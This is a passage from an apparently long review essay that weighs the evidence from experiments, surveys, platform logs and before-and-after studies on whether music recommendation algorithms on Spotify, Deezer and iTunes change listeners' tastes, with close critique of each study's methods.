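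The clearest lasting change was in what people knew about electronic music. Before the sessions, 79 percent of the varied group disagreed that it mostly has acoustic instruments. Only about half disagreed after the sessions, and about half still did four weeks later. People in the trance group, who had heard few acoustic instruments, hardly changed their minds. This is the "learning" explanation for the rock listener's jazz, in which hearing a genre can correct a person's idea of it without making them like it more.

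The treatment was small, so we can conclude less from a weak result. The 20 three-minute mixes add up to one hour of music. Over the twelve weeks, participants whose listening the researchers could track played an average of 1,479 songs, or more than 70 hours at three minutes each. Because the sessions were all different, the study did not test the effect of hearing the same songs repeatedly.

### Exploring a new genre on Spotify

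Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, asked participants to pick a genre they were curious about from a list of 13, with the genres furthest from their current listening at the top. The study's tool then saved a playlist from that genre to each participant's Spotify account. Over six weeks, participants came back three times to adjust the playlist with a slider, which ran from the genre's most typical songs to those most like what they already played. The analysis covers 338 people who completed at least two sessions, of whom 251 completed all four.

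Liang and Willemsen randomly gave half the participants a first playlist of mostly typical songs and the other half one of mostly personalised songs. This first playlist was the "nudge". People who started with typical songs set the slider slightly further from their own taste in the second session, but this effect had faded by the later sessions.

To look for a change in preference, the researchers compared each person's most-played Spotify tracks with the chosen genre on four features: energy, mood, danceability and acousticness. After six weeks, the average distance between the tracks and the genre had shrunk by 0.034, a small change but clearly more than chance. If a listener's top tracks differed from the genre only in energy, which Spotify scores from 0 to 1, a change of that size could move her average from 0.700 to 0.666, for example.

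It is much less clear that this shift reflects a change in taste. The researchers had asked participants to listen to the playlists, and those plays count towards a person's top tracks. Participants who used Spotify less moved further towards the genre, as we would expect if the playlists made up a larger share of their listening. Liang and Willemsen say they cannot tell whether the tool caused the change, and the study had no comparison group without it. The best causal evidence is that participants randomly assigned to start with typical songs moved further than those assigned to start with personalised ones. But that difference could also come from playing different playlists.

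Participants' answers do not suggest that they came to like the genre more. They found the playlists more personal and more helpful as the weeks went on, but no more satisfying. The share who played their playlist more than once fell from 86 percent after the first session to 55 percent after the third. The study ended with the last session, so it cannot show whether anyone kept listening once the requests stopped.

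### Judgements that follow a displayed score

A recommendation can also change a judgement without repeated listening. In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018), Adomavicius, Bockstedt, Curley and Zhang showed people star ratings that supposedly predicted how much they would like a song, and asked what they would pay for it. In one experiment the ratings were random, yet people offered more for songs with more stars. The effect remained when everyone had to listen to a sample just before naming a price. In earlier experiments by the same team, people's own ratings also moved toward the predicted ones.

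This is strong evidence that a displayed score affects what people say a song is worth, but weak evidence that it changes their taste. Anchoring, the tendency for a number someone has just seen to pull their own estimate towards it, could explain the result. A listener who thinks a song is worth somewhere between 50 cents and a dollar may settle on 90 cents if the screen shows four and a half stars and 60 cents if it shows two, even though the song sounds the same to her in both cases. She may also reason that the stars are based on her listening history and could reflect something she doesn't know, which would be sensible if the stars were real.

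An anchoring effect should fade once the score is no longer shown. Researchers could test this by asking the same people again some weeks later, without stars, and checking whether the songs with high scores still have an advantage. A score could also have a lasting effect indirectly, because if it leads someone to buy a song and play it thirty times, the repeated listening may change how much they like it.

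Streaming services mostly don't show predicted ratings, but a label such as "made for you" could have a similar effect on what people report. Anchored answers can also end up in the recommender's training data. Porcaro and colleagues mention simulations in which recommendations distort users' ratings, and the distorted ratings then make later recommendations less diverse.

### What listeners say about algorithms

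A simpler approach is to ask people whether recommendations have changed their taste. For *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music*, Porcaro and Monaldi (2025) interviewed 21 Italian listeners in late 2023, for about 17 minutes each, and analysed which emotionally loaded words tended to occur together. Nearly half the passages belonged to a group marked by the words "Spotify", "influence", "TikTok", "platform" and "playlist". "Algorithm" belonged to a smaller group with more formal words. Porcaro and Monaldi take this to mean that listeners feel close to the platforms they use but detached from the software that picks the songs.

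The interviews provide little evidence of how much recommendations influence listeners. Each interview began with a statement that many studies are highlighting "the influence of music recommendations on listening preferences", so participants could be expected to talk about influence. One listener said that algorithms suggest bands similar to the three or four they usually play, and that some turn out to be really interesting. That sounds more like finding music to suit an existing taste than acquiring a new one.

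Reusch, Bomnüter and Ellersdorfer surveyed 129 Spotify users aged 25 to 34 for *The Soundtrack of Discovery*. People who thought more highly of Spotify's recommendations also reported that their musical taste had expanded more. Their awareness of the algorithm made no meaningful difference. The first result could mean that good recommendations broaden taste. It could equally mean that people whose taste was broadening anyway got more out of the recommendations, or that people who are pleased with Spotify answer both sets of questions favourably.

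Self-reports are weak evidence of what caused a change in taste, even when people answer carefully. A listener cannot know what she would like now if she had never used a recommender, and she may not notice its influence. In experiments by Szpunar and colleagues, people who heard music in the background came to like it more, although they were often poor at recognising it. A listener who doesn't remember hearing a song cannot report that hearing it made her like it.

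People's memory of their earlier taste is also unreliable. At the end of the electronic music study, participants rated how open they had been before it began, and the average was 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is almost neutral. Yet before the study, the typical participant had said they were open to an hour of electronic music twice a week. The two scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that participants remembered themselves as less open than they had been. This made the study seem to have changed them more than the earlier questionnaires show.

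### Volunteers and expected answers

The participants in the two longer studies were paid volunteers from Prolific, a recruitment website, and were probably easier to interest in new music than most people. Three-quarters of those in the electronic music study were already open to the genre at the start. Porcaro and colleagues suggest that people who weren't would have been reluctant to sign up for a month of it, even for money. The participants' initial openness could make the effect look smaller than it would be elsewhere, because scores near the top of a scale have little room to rise. Liang and Willemsen's participants chose a genre they wanted to know better, so their results may not apply to people whose streaming service recommends a genre they didn't ask for.

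Small samples also make it risky to conclude that something had no effect. Porcaro and colleagues recruited enough people to detect a medium-sized difference between the varied group and the trance group. They estimated that openness changed by 0.1 points more in one group than in the other, with a standard error of 0.27. That estimate is compatible with a true difference of 0.4 points in either direction on the five-point scale.

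People in a study also tend to give the answers they think the researchers hope for, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who is paid to hear electronic music every weekday and answers the same questions about it week after week can easily guess what the study is about. Szpunar and colleagues guarded against this by telling the students who counted notes that the experiment was about speed and accuracy. That cover story would be hard to keep up for twelve weeks. A more practical safeguard is a comparison group that answers the same questionnaires but hears other music. Both of Porcaro's groups heard electronic music, and all of Liang and Willemsen's participants explored a new genre, so neither study can separate the effect of the music from the effect of taking part.

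## Comparing chosen and recommended listening in platform logs

Streaming services record what millions of people play outside of any study. These logs avoid the weaknesses of the listener studies, which rely on small samples and paid volunteers who may give the answers they think researchers expect. The logs also show whether the user or the service chose each song, so researchers can compare chosen and recommended listening. But users decide when to let the service choose, and they may do so when they want a different kind of music.

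### Narrower recommended listening on Spotify

Anderson and colleagues compared chosen and recommended listening across about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million Spotify users in the first 28 days of July 2019. They included only paying subscribers, because the free version limits what people can play on demand and how often they can skip. They gave each user two generalist-specialist scores, one for chosen ("organic") listening and one for recommended ("programmed") listening. The programmed score was higher for the vast majority of users, which means that their recommended listening was narrower than their chosen listening.

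Anderson and colleagues offer two explanations. Recommendations may push people towards narrower listening, or people may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same and choose for themselves when they want to explore. For example, a woman might start a radio station from a rock song because she wants an hour of similar rock. Later she searches for a folk album and then plays a jazz playlist. Her programmed listening is all rock and her organic listening covers folk and jazz, although the radio station has not affected her taste. Without it, she might have spent the hour playing rock albums.

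*Tracing Affordance and Item Adoption on Music Streaming Platforms* (Shakespeare and Roth, 2021) cites the Spotify result as evidence that algorithms "change our minds" instead of "reading" them. The comparison doesn't establish this, because a radio station that perfectly predicted this woman's taste would also play her only rock.

The service's own choices probably account for some of the gap. The rankers that Hansen compared relied more on familiar kinds of music as they got better at predicting plays. But logs of plays do not show how much of the gap comes from what the service offers and how much from how people respond to it. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a news recommender, had records of both recommendations and clicks. The most common subject made up 37 percent of the recommended articles but 69 percent of the clicks. Clicks were much less varied than recommendations,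 although part of that difference arose because there were few clicks to measure.

The generalist-specialist score has a similar weakness. Suppose a service picks rock or jazz for someone with equal probability, and all songs in a genre have the same vector, at right angles to the other genre's. Over hundreds of plays, the score will be close to 0.71. Over two plays, half the time both songs will come from the same genre and the score will be 1, so the average is about 0.85. Anderson and colleagues describe no adjustment for the number of plays when they compare the two kinds of listening. Their users averaged about 700 plays in the month, so the problem probably matters only for people who rarely use recommendations.

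Programmed listening on Spotify also includes charts and playlists compiled by human editors. An editor's playlist of 1990s rock gives everyone who plays it the same narrow range of music, with no prediction of their individual tastes. The gap therefore cannot be attributed to personalisation alone.

### Breadth from one year to the next

Anderson and colleagues also followed subscribers from July 2018 to July 2019. They ranked each person's score against those of people who played a similar number of songs, so that a change in how much someone listened would not look like a change in breadth. The July 2018 scores correlated at 0.72 with the next month's scores and at 0.56 with those a year later.

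Some of this movement is noise, since one month is a small sample of a person's listening. If noise were the only reason the first two months differed, people's underlying breadth in the two Julys would have a correlation of about 0.78 (0.56 ÷ 0.72), so breadth is fairly lasting. Taste could still change, because the score measures how spread out a person's songs are, not which songs they are. Someone who plays only rock one July and only jazz the next could have the same score both times.

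The researchers split subscribers into those whose listening had broadened over the year and those whose listening had narrowed. The group that broadened got a smaller share of its plays from radio, editorial playlists and charts, and a larger share from playlists in users' own libraries. The researchers conclude that people diversify their listening by moving away from programmed listening.

The differences are modest. The largest are around 0.3 on a log-odds scale, roughly the gap between getting 30 percent and 24 percent of plays from a source. The published chart also compares the two groups' plays only in July 2019, so it would look much the same if people whose listening later broadened were already using fewer recommendations in 2018.

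Even a real shift away from recommendations could broaden someone's listening without any change in taste. Suppose half of a listener's plays are recommended and all rock, while the half she chooses is split equally between rock and jazz. Overall, three-quarters of her plays are rock, and her score is 0.79. If she stops using recommendations, her plays are half rock and half jazz, and her score falls to 0.71. The lower score means broader listening, though she chooses the same mix of music as before. Curiosity about new music could also cause the shift away from recommendations, by leading someone to search more and build more playlists.

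### Staying and subscribing

Broad listeners, or generalists, were more likely than specialists to stay with Spotify. Among the least active subscribers of July 2018, the share who had left a year later was 25 percentage points higher for specialists than for generalists (30 versus 5 points above the average for all subscribers). Among highly active subscribers, the gap was about 10 points. Generalists on the free version were also more likely to start paying. Among the most active free users, the rate was 35 points higher for extreme generalists than for extreme specialists (38 versus 3 points above average).

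These gaps are large, but they don't show that broader listening makes people stay or subscribe. As Anderson and colleagues point out, keen music lovers may both listen widely and keep using the service. Shared accounts could produce the same pattern, since a family's combined plays look diverse and a family may be slower to cancel. People with wide interests may also gain more from paying, because the free version restricts what they can play.

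The two associations together also do not show that recommendations drive subscribers away. Even if broad listening did keep people subscribed, recommendations would drive them away in this way only if they made a person's listening narrower than it would otherwise have been. The comparison of organic and programmed plays does not show whether they do.

### Who responds to relevance

The same paper includes a randomised experiment on a different question. For one week, Spotify tested three ways of ranking songs for 540,000 users of its free version who played its "All Out" playlists, each covering one decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. The first ranked songs by popularity. The second ranked them by relevance, meaning the similarity between a song's vector and the centre of the user's listening. The third used the neural network that Spotify had trained to predict song completions. Each ranking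 selected 70 to 100 songs from a pool of more than 400, and the app played songs from that selection in random order.

| Change of ranking | Listeners | Songs played | Songs skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance instead of popularity | Generalists | +10.03% | +4.71% |
| Relevance instead of popularity | Specialists | +25.66% | +2.89% |
| Neural network instead of relevance | Generalists | +1.82% | +0.90% |
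| Neural network instead of relevance | Specialists | +1.30% | −9.76% |

Ranking songs by relevance led to more plays than ranking them by popularity for both groups, but the gain was two and a half times as large for specialists. Much of the difference may be due to how the ranking measures relevance, which is by how close a song is to the centre of a user's listening. A specialist's centre is close to most of the songs they play. Someone who splits their time between rock and jazz has a centre halfway between the two, so the ranking favours songs that mix them, which this person may like less than either genre.

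The experiment shows which listeners respond to relevance, but it does not show whether anyone's taste changed. Spotify randomised the rankings, but people were already generalists or specialists before the week began. The researchers counted plays and skips during the test and did not measure whether anyone's listening became narrower afterwards. We would expect a specialist whose taste had stayed the same to play more songs when they resemble old favourites.

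### Four types of Deezer user

Villermet and colleagues followed Deezer subscribers through 2019 and sorted them into four types according to who chose the songs they played. The researchers say the types are convenient divisions of a continuous range, not natural groups. The table shows how the typical member of each type reached songs, and the average share of plays that went to the 73 most popular artists, who received a quarter of all plays in the data.

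| Type | Share of users | Chosen by the user | Chosen by algorithm | Chosen by editors | Plays of the top 73 artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very organic | 62% | 94% | 2% | 4% | 29% |
| Organic | 19% | 70% | 23% | 7% | 22% |
| Algorithmic | 11% | 36% | 58% | 6% | 17% |
| Editorial | 8% | 55% | 7% | 38% | 29% |

Algorithms supplied a larger share of plays for less popular artists, and editors a larger share for more popular ones. Algorithms supplied 9 percent of the plays of the top 73 artists, but 15 to 18 percent of the plays of less popular ones. Editors supplied 8 percent of the plays of artists in the more popular half of the data and 5 percent in the less popular half. The same pattern appeared in all four types of user, so it does not come only from different people using the two kinds of recommendation. A study that treats all programmed listening as one category, as the Spotify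 comparison does, can miss this difference.

The four types also differed in the music they chose for themselves. Villermet and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because the way people use the service may shape their listening, or their listening may determine how they use it. They suggest the term "filter niches" instead of "filter bubbles", since a recommendation's effect seems to depend on the kind of user and the kind of guidance.

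Very organic users, who mostly chose their own music, repeated songs the most, while even moderate use of recommendations went with more exploration. This doesn't contradict the Spotify study, which measured how varied people's listening was rather than how often they repeated songs. Someone who plays a thousand techno tracks once each hears more new songs than someone who plays ten songs from ten genres a hundred times each, but has narrower taste. Recommendations could easily bring people more new songs that are also more alike.

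Villermet and colleagues also compared the users with French radio stations. All four types of user repeated songs less than most stations did, though two public stations, France Musique and FIP, repeated them less than any type of user. Recommendations can therefore seem varied compared with most radio stations even if they seem narrow compared with what people choose themselves.

Orange's *Music recommendation algorithms* describes a study in which three of the telecom company's sociologists followed 4,000 randomly selected users of a streaming platform for five months. They found that users chose most of the music themselves, across more than 17 million streams. Apart from charts, most types of recommendation led people to lesser-known artists than the average first play of a song did, and algorithms had the strongest effect.

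The Orange researchers also found that some genres, including jazz, blues and dance, had a larger share of guided listening. They explain that people often play these genres in the background, for example to create a calm atmosphere. If so, the rock listener's new jazz plays may partly reflect how often she lets the service choose background music.

### Songs that enter a user's own collection

If people later choose a recommended song for themselves, that is better evidence that they like it. Shakespeare and Roth looked for such cases in two years of listening by 2,701 Deezer users. All had joined in September 2017, and none had gone more than ten days without using the service. They counted a song as adopted if the user first played it through a recommendation and later chose to play it themselves.

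They gave less weight to songs that users had heard many times before adopting them, because the recommendation may then have had less influence. If $r(s)$ is the number of recommended plays of song $s$ before its first organic play, the adoption rate is

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_{s\ \text{adopted}} r(s)^{-0.5}}{\text{adopted songs}+\text{recommended songs never played organically}}.$$

Suppose a user hears ten recommended songs and adopts two, one after a single play and the other after four. The first counts as 1 and the second as 0.5, so the rate is 1.5 ÷ 10, or 0.15, although the share of songs adopted is 0.20. The share is always at least as high as the rate because each adopted song counts for at most 1.

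The rate for algorithmic recommendations was 0.25 among the users who relied on them least and 0.09 among those who relied on them most. Shakespeare and Roth suggest that heavy users treat recommendations like radio and let them run. People who seldom use recommendations may also turn to them mainly when looking for songs to keep.

The heavy users heard so many recommendations that songs adopted from algorithms still made up about 8 percent of the different songs they played organically, after the same weighting, compared with 1 percent for the lightest users. The paper's printed formula would give far smaller values, so the researchers presumably divided the weighted number of adopted songs by the number of organic songs. When they credited later plays of adopted songs to the original recommendation, listening appeared less organic in all four user groups.

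Comparing recommended listening with listening people choose themselves misses any effect that recommendations have already had on people's own playlists. A small gap could mean that recommendations have no influence, or that they have influenced both kinds of listening.

Adoption can also overstate the effect of recommendations. The users were new to Deezer, so a song they already loved would count as adopted if the service played it before they searched for it. Even if the song was new to them, they might have heard it on the radio later and looked it up without the recommendation.

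It is also unclear how well algorithmic discoveries last. Orange found that users replayed them less than songs they had discovered in other ways. *Consumer satisfaction with new content discovery through algorithmic and human recommendations* (Moreau, Viotto da Cruz and Wikström, 2025) was more favourable to algorithms. It followed 9,778 subscribers to a large European service who discovered 4,136 new songs through algorithms or human-curated playlists, and counted how often they later played the songs organically. Songs discovered through algorithms generally got more of these plays, especially if they were by lesser-known artists. Human-curated playlists did better at introducing artists the user did not know.

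The two findings may not conflict, because they come from different comparisons. Orange's other routes to discovery include searching and browsing an artist's albums. People who search for a song usually have a reason to expect that they will like it, so those songs have an advantage over the service's picks. Moreau and colleagues make a fairer comparison, between two kinds of recommendation. They treat repeated organic plays as a sign that a song matched the listener's preferences, but the same plays would appear if the song had changed those preferences.

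### How listeners enter unfamiliar genres

A change in taste would more often mean coming to like a genre than a single song. In *Familiarizing with Music*, Moscati, Afchar and colleagues (2025) studied how 4,070 Deezer users started listening to kinds of music they had not played before. They grouped songs that appeared together on users' playlists into 128 clusters, roughly equivalent to genres. They used each person's first six months of listening in 2022 to establish which clusters that person already played, then followed the first songs the person played from each new one.

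People tended to start with popular songs on the edge of a cluster and move towards less popular songs nearer its centre. The researchers' fitted model gives a sense of the size of the change. For someone with a middling interest in unfamiliar music, the first song is about 9 percent further from the centre than the cluster's average song, and the tenth is about 24 percent closer. Over the same ten songs, popularity falls from about 27 to 13 percent above the cluster's average. (Popularity here is the logarithm of a song's plays, so the first song has far more than 27 percent extra plays.)

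We might see this pattern if people gradually acquired a taste for a genre. A rock fan could start with a famous jazz-rock track, get used to the sound and move on to more typical jazz. But the same path could appear without any change in taste. Songs on the edge of jazz are close to other genres, so a rock fan exploring jazz will probably hear them first. The service may also recommend the hits first, and Moscati and colleagues did not separate songs that people sought out from songs that played without being chosen. Some users may already have known the genre for years from the radio.

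Data selection could also produce part of the pattern. The researchers left out songs that a user played only once, so the path includes only songs people returned to. Also, only people who keep exploring a genre reach a tenth song. If those people liked typical jazz from the start, the later part of the path would look more typical even if no individual listener had shifted toward typical songs.

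The study also compared users' listening with how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that unfamiliar styles intrigued them. In the week after the first six months, users who answered 1 entered about 7 new clusters on average, and those who answered 4 entered about 8.5. Across all users, the answers had a correlation of only 0.06 with the number of new clusters, and 0.19 with the diversity of listening. People who say they want new music play somewhat more of it, but the answer predicts little about any one person's listening.

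### What listening logs can establish

Researchers can use logs to measure associations very precisely and to see how much people differ. The Spotify data cover more than 100 million subscribers, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the narrower programmed listening. But a large sample does not remove the difference between the occasions when people use recommendations and those when they choose for themselves. If every subscriber turned to radio stations when they wanted more of the same, the gap would be just as clear as if the stations had narrowed everyone's taste.

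The order of events is more informative. If someone had been choosing a song themselves for a year before the service first recommended it, the recommendation cannot have started the habit. If the recommendation came first, it could have started the habit, but the log does not show what the person would have played without it.

Logs also do not record why people pressed play. Thomas Louail, who worked on the Deezer study of four user types, said in Koppe (2021), *Do algorithms keep playing the same old song?*, that "we know nothing about listeners' expectations" or the contexts in which they use recommendations. His project later added questionnaires, including the one that Moscati and colleagues used. But answers about someone's general interest in new music do not show whether they played jazz on a particular day because they love it or because guests were coming.

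*Before They Were Cool* (2026) uses records from 2005 to 2013 on Last.fm, a site where people log their listening, to study how early fans respond when an artist suddenly becomes popular. Fans might play the artist because they have heard the songs again, because they see that others are listening, or because a radio station or playlist selected the song. The logs do not show which of these reasons led to a play, and artists do not become popular at random. The paper proposes looking for cases where exposure varied for reasons unrelated to taste, such as a broadcast that reached some regions before others. Listening in the later regions would then show what people in the earlier regions might have played without the broadcast.

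## Listening before and after a change in exposure

Many people who now stream music used to buy it. Researchers with records from both periods can compare each person's listening before and after the switch, so lasting differences between people can't explain any change they find. But people usually choose when to switch, and whatever prompted them to do so may also have changed what they played.

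### Starting to use Spotify

Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg (2018), in *Changing Their Tune*, used records from a service that tracks what its members play on more than 100 devices and music players, including iTunes, Winamp and Spotify. Of 4,033 active members, 507 started using Spotify between May 2014 and August 2015, and 1,471 never used it.

The adopters were younger than the non-adopters and already played more songs by fewer artists. The researchers therefore used 12 weeks of earlier listening, along with details such as age, to estimate each person's probability of adopting Spotify. They paired 448 adopters with 448 non-adopters who had similar probabilities, then compared how much each group's listening changed over the same weeks, a method called difference in differences. If adopters' weekly plays rose by 60 and their matches' rose by 10, the estimated effect would be 50 extra plays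 a week.

| Effect of adopting Spotify | First two weeks | Weeks 2 to 24 | Week 25 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs played per week, on all players | +132% | +63% | +49% |
| Different artists per week | +62% | +31% | +32% |
| Different genres per week | +43% | +23% | +22% |
| Share of artists new to the listener (15% before) | +14 points | +4.5 points | +3.2 points |
| Share of new artists played more than once (60% before) | −9.3 points | −4.4 points | −4.0 points |
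| Plays of the best new song, relative to the listener's top song | +13 points | +5.6 points | +4.9 points |

The share of artists a person played who were among the region's 100 most popular also fell, from 17 percent to about 14 percent at first and 16 percent in the long run. The long-run drop was only marginally significant.

Some of the initial jump in plays follows from the definition of adoption. About 11 percent of the weeks in the data had no plays, but an adopter must have played something in the week of adoption. The tracker also misses FM radio, so someone who swapped an hour of radio for an hour of Spotify would appear to be listening more, and to more artists, even if the songs were the same. But the increase in variety lasted for up to a year, so people were doing more than briefly trying out a new app.

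### Free music or better recommendations

Datta and colleagues think the main cause was price. An iTunes user pays for each new song, while a Spotify user can try another at no extra cost. Stanford GSB's *How Spotify Broadens Your Musical Tastes* quotes Bronnenberg describing the change as a "cost shock".

Suppose the rock listener values a jazz track at 30 cents, but it costs a dollar. She won't buy it, but she will play it once she can do so for free. The jazz plays in her log then look like a new interest, though she likes jazz exactly as much as before.

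Price can also explain why people's typical discoveries got worse while their best ones got better. Someone paying a dollar a song buys only songs she expects to play often. When songs are free, she tries many more, including some she won't want to hear again. But trying more songs also improves her chances of finding an excellent one, even if her taste stays the same. If the appeal of new songs is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of two will average 0.67 and the best of ten 0.91.

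Several details suggest that the recommender was not the main cause. Members had joined the tracking service to get music recommendations, so the non-adopters had access to a recommender too. Spotify launched Discover Weekly, its personalised playlist of unfamiliar songs, less than two weeks before the data ended. The results held without the final weeks of data, after Spotify had improved its recommendations. People whose listening had been narrow gained the most. Their share of new artists rose by about 5 percentage points, compared with 2 for everyone else. This makes sense if the cost of buying music had kept them from trying new artists.

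Even so, Spotify was already suggesting playlists in 2014, and the study cannot separate the effect of those suggestions from the effect of free access. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot identify the mechanism in satisfactory detail and that personalised recommendations may also matter.

It would help to know what people listened to after leaving Spotify. In the study, 98 percent of plays of songs discovered on Spotify also took place there, as expected, since playing them on iTunes meant buying them. If former users went back to buying music and chose genres they had never bought before, price could not explain the difference, but having discovered those genres on Spotify still could.

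### Whether Spotify made listeners more alike

The same research group also studied whether adopting Spotify makes people's listening more alike. *The Impact of Music Streaming on the Similarity of Listening Behavior* (Knox, Datta and Bronnenberg, 2017) reported that pairs of people became less similar after adoption, and that this lasted at least five months. The group's later Tilburg University working paper, *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020), found instead that they became more similar. Similarity fell only when the analysis adjusted for people listening to a larger range of music.

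An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose two people each choose 10 artists at random from a catalogue of 100. On average they will share one artist (10 × 10 ÷ 100). If each chooses 20, they will share four on average, even though nothing has steered them towards the same music. If they share three instead, their overlap has tripled, but their extra choices have overlapped less than random choices would on average.

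The unadjusted figure is better for judging whether two Spotify users are likely to know the same artists. The adjusted figure is better for judging whether Spotify steers people towards the same music, but it depends on how much overlap the researchers expect by chance. Neither can show whether people's tastes became less alike, because the listening of two people with different but fixed tastes would also diverge once they could afford to explore those tastes.

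In later work, *Platform-Guided Consumption Similarity*, Knox and Datta (2023) set out to test whether Spotify makes people's listening more similar by promoting particular artists. *Does Music Streaming Favor the Mainstream?*, a short research summary from the Marketing Science Institute, concludes that algorithms appear to make listeners more alike by favouring promoted artists. It adds that streaming expands people's listening and leaves aggregate diversity largely unchanged.

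### A recommender added to iTunes

Adopting Spotify changes both the price of music and the recommendations. In *Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?*, Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues (2014) studied something closer to a change in recommendations alone. In 2007, some iTunes users installed a free add-on that suggested songs by artists similar to the one playing. It also let them browse the play histories of people with similar libraries on a website. Users still had to buy or download the music.

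When someone installed the add-on, it read the date they had added each song to their library, so the researchers could see what they had collected before installing it. The researchers compared 858 people who installed it in March with 858 matched people who installed it in May or later. The before period was January and February, and the after period was March and April, when the second group still did not have the add-on.

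The share of pairs of people in the March group who had added songs by at least one artist in common rose from 24 percent before the group joined to 46 percent afterwards. In the comparison group it stayed at about 20 percent, so the estimated effect was 23 percentage points.

Much of this came from people adding more music. The March group added 78 percent more songs than before, while the comparison group added 8 percent fewer. To separate volume from a change in the kind of music, the researchers drew random samples from the later period that matched the number of songs in the earlier one. The effect fell from 23 points to 10. By this calculation, a little over half of the increase came from volume and the rest from people choosing more similar artists. Other measures of overlap also split the increase roughly equally between the two.

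The volume share is probably too low, because the researchers sampled songs but measured overlap in artists. Suppose someone buys one ten-song album in the first period and two, by different artists, in the second. A random ten of the second period's twenty songs will almost certainly include both artists, so the person still appears to have twice as many artists as before. Any extra overlap is then counted as a change in the kind of music, although the person only bought another album. The method treats each purchase as independent of the others, which is a poor assumption when people buy albums.

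About half of those who joined in March removed the add-on before the study ended, and Hosanagar and colleagues left them out of the main analysis. To test how much this mattered, they replaced half of the March group with people from the comparison group, as if everyone who left had gone back to their old habits. The volume-adjusted effect on shared artists fell to 4 points but remained statistically significant. The effect on their main measure, which was based on the cosine similarity of people's collections, was no longer significant.

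The add-on's design helps explain the overlap. Two people playing the same artist saw the same suggestions, and anyone who bought a song they had found in another user's play history then had that song in common with them. But the group's purchases became less concentrated on a few artists. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.906 to 0.877, while it barely changed in the comparison group. People shared more because each of them had collected a wider range of artists.

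After the adjustment for volume, the add-on made people more alike and Spotify made them less alike. This may be because a recommender that gives many people the same suggestions makes their choices more similar, while free access to a huge catalogue lets them follow their own interests. This is only a guess, because the studies also differ in their adjustments, and one measured additions to a library while the other measured plays. Hosanagar and colleagues say that they are not studying preferences and that the overlap could come from people learning about more artists.

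### Artists that spread between users

Recommenders are one of several ways people find music, along with friends, concerts and travel. *Link Me Baby One More Time* cites a 2020 study by Ternovski and Yasseri in which live events increased how much attendees and their friends listened to the performers.

Arvidsson, Hedström and Keuschnigg (2025), in *Wide Social Influence and the Emergence of the Unexpected*, studied whether Spotify users take up an artist after someone they follow has done so, especially when the artist is outside their usual taste. Their data cover more than a million users, according to Linköping University (2025), and include public playlists and records of who follows whom.

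People who follow each other often have similar taste, so they might discover the same artist independently. To account for this, the researchers used playlists to describe each user's taste each month across 300 "topics", such as East Coast hip-hop or death metal. They matched each exposed user with unexposed users who had been about equally likely to encounter the artist, and checked that the groups had similar tastes. The matching also helps rule out automated recommendations as an explanation, because people with similar taste profiles should get similar recommendations whether or not someone they follow has found the artist.

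The table gives the number of exposed users who took up the artist within a week. Some of these people would have found the artist anyway, so the counts don't measure influence. The researchers estimated influence by comparing the exposed users with the matched users.

| How well the artist fits the user's taste | Taste shared with followed users | Adoptions per million exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly | Low | 247 |
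| Poorly | High | 325 |
| Well | Low | 1,060 |
| Well | High | 2,482 |

Overall, about one exposure in 860 on Spotify preceded an adoption. This is much lower than the adoption rates for recommended songs on Deezer, but the rates are not directly comparable. The Deezer users had already heard the song, whereas a Spotify user counted as exposed when someone they followed had taken up the artist, and may never have noticed.

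In the estimates, people with similar taste influenced each other more, but people with less similar taste exposed each other to more unfamiliar artists. In the researchers' simulations, an unexpected hit was most likely when tastes partly overlapped, because people met unfamiliar music from sources they were still willing to follow. If recommenders work similarly, the rock listener would be more likely to try jazz from a station that also plays rock she likes than from one that plays only jazz.

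The matching relies on past playlists being a good guide to taste. Arvidsson and colleagues state this assumption, but it may not fully hold. Spotify bases recommendations partly on plays, searches and skips, so two people with matching playlists could still get different recommendations. Two friends who went to the same festival might also both add an artist they saw there, with no influence through Spotify.

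### Travel and lockdown

Kim, Askin and Evans (2024), in *Disrupted routines anticipate musical exploration*, followed 44,794 Deezer users in nine countries from 2018 to 2020. For each month, they averaged the vectors of the songs a person played and measured the distance from that person's average over the previous six months. They called this distance taste exploration, although it measures what people played rather than what they liked. They also used the locations in the listening records to estimate how far each person had travelled.

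Before the pandemic, people's listening differed more from their usual music in months when they travelled further from home. Their listening also shifted towards what people played in the place they visited, especially when local listening was very different from listening at home.

People who like novelty might both travel more and explore more music, so Kim and colleagues compared each person with themselves over time and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in a given month. They also checked whether a trip was associated with exploration in the three months before or after it. They found a clear association only in the month of the trip, whereas a general love of novelty should have increased exploration in the other months too.

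The researchers adjusted for the share of each person's plays that came from algorithms, but not for changes in what the algorithms recommended. If Deezer offered more Brazilian music to a Londoner in Rio, some of the apparent effect of travel would come from the recommender. The same analysis found that people explored less in months when they relied more on algorithms. But as in the Spotify logs, they may have turned to algorithms when they wanted familiar music.

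Kim and colleagues conclude that travel has a lasting influence on taste. They took the distance between a month's listening and the previous six months' listening, then subtracted the distance between that month's and the next six months'. Suppose the music a listener plays during a month abroad is 0.30 away from her earlier music. If she returns to her old habits, it is also 0.30 away from her later music, and the score is zero. If she keeps some of the new music and the second distance is 0.25, the score is 0.05. Longer trips were associated with higher scores.

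The check on timing suggests that most of the change did not last. If travellers had kept playing the new music, their listening in the month after a trip would also have been far from that of the previous six months, five of which came before the trip. But Kim and colleagues found no clear association between travel and exploration in the following month. Both results could be right if people kept a small part of the new music and dropped the rest. Some travellers may also have still been abroad in the following months, making the trip's influence look more lasting than it was.

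The pandemic was a change that people did not choose. South Africa imposed a strict national lockdown on 26 March 2020, while Australia had looser restrictions. Listening in the two countries had followed similar trends before the lockdown. Afterwards, South African users moved further from their usual music than Australian users did, and the effect was stronger among those who stayed in one place. Total listening hardly changed, so the South Africans were not exploring more just because they had more time for music.

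### When people choose the change themselves

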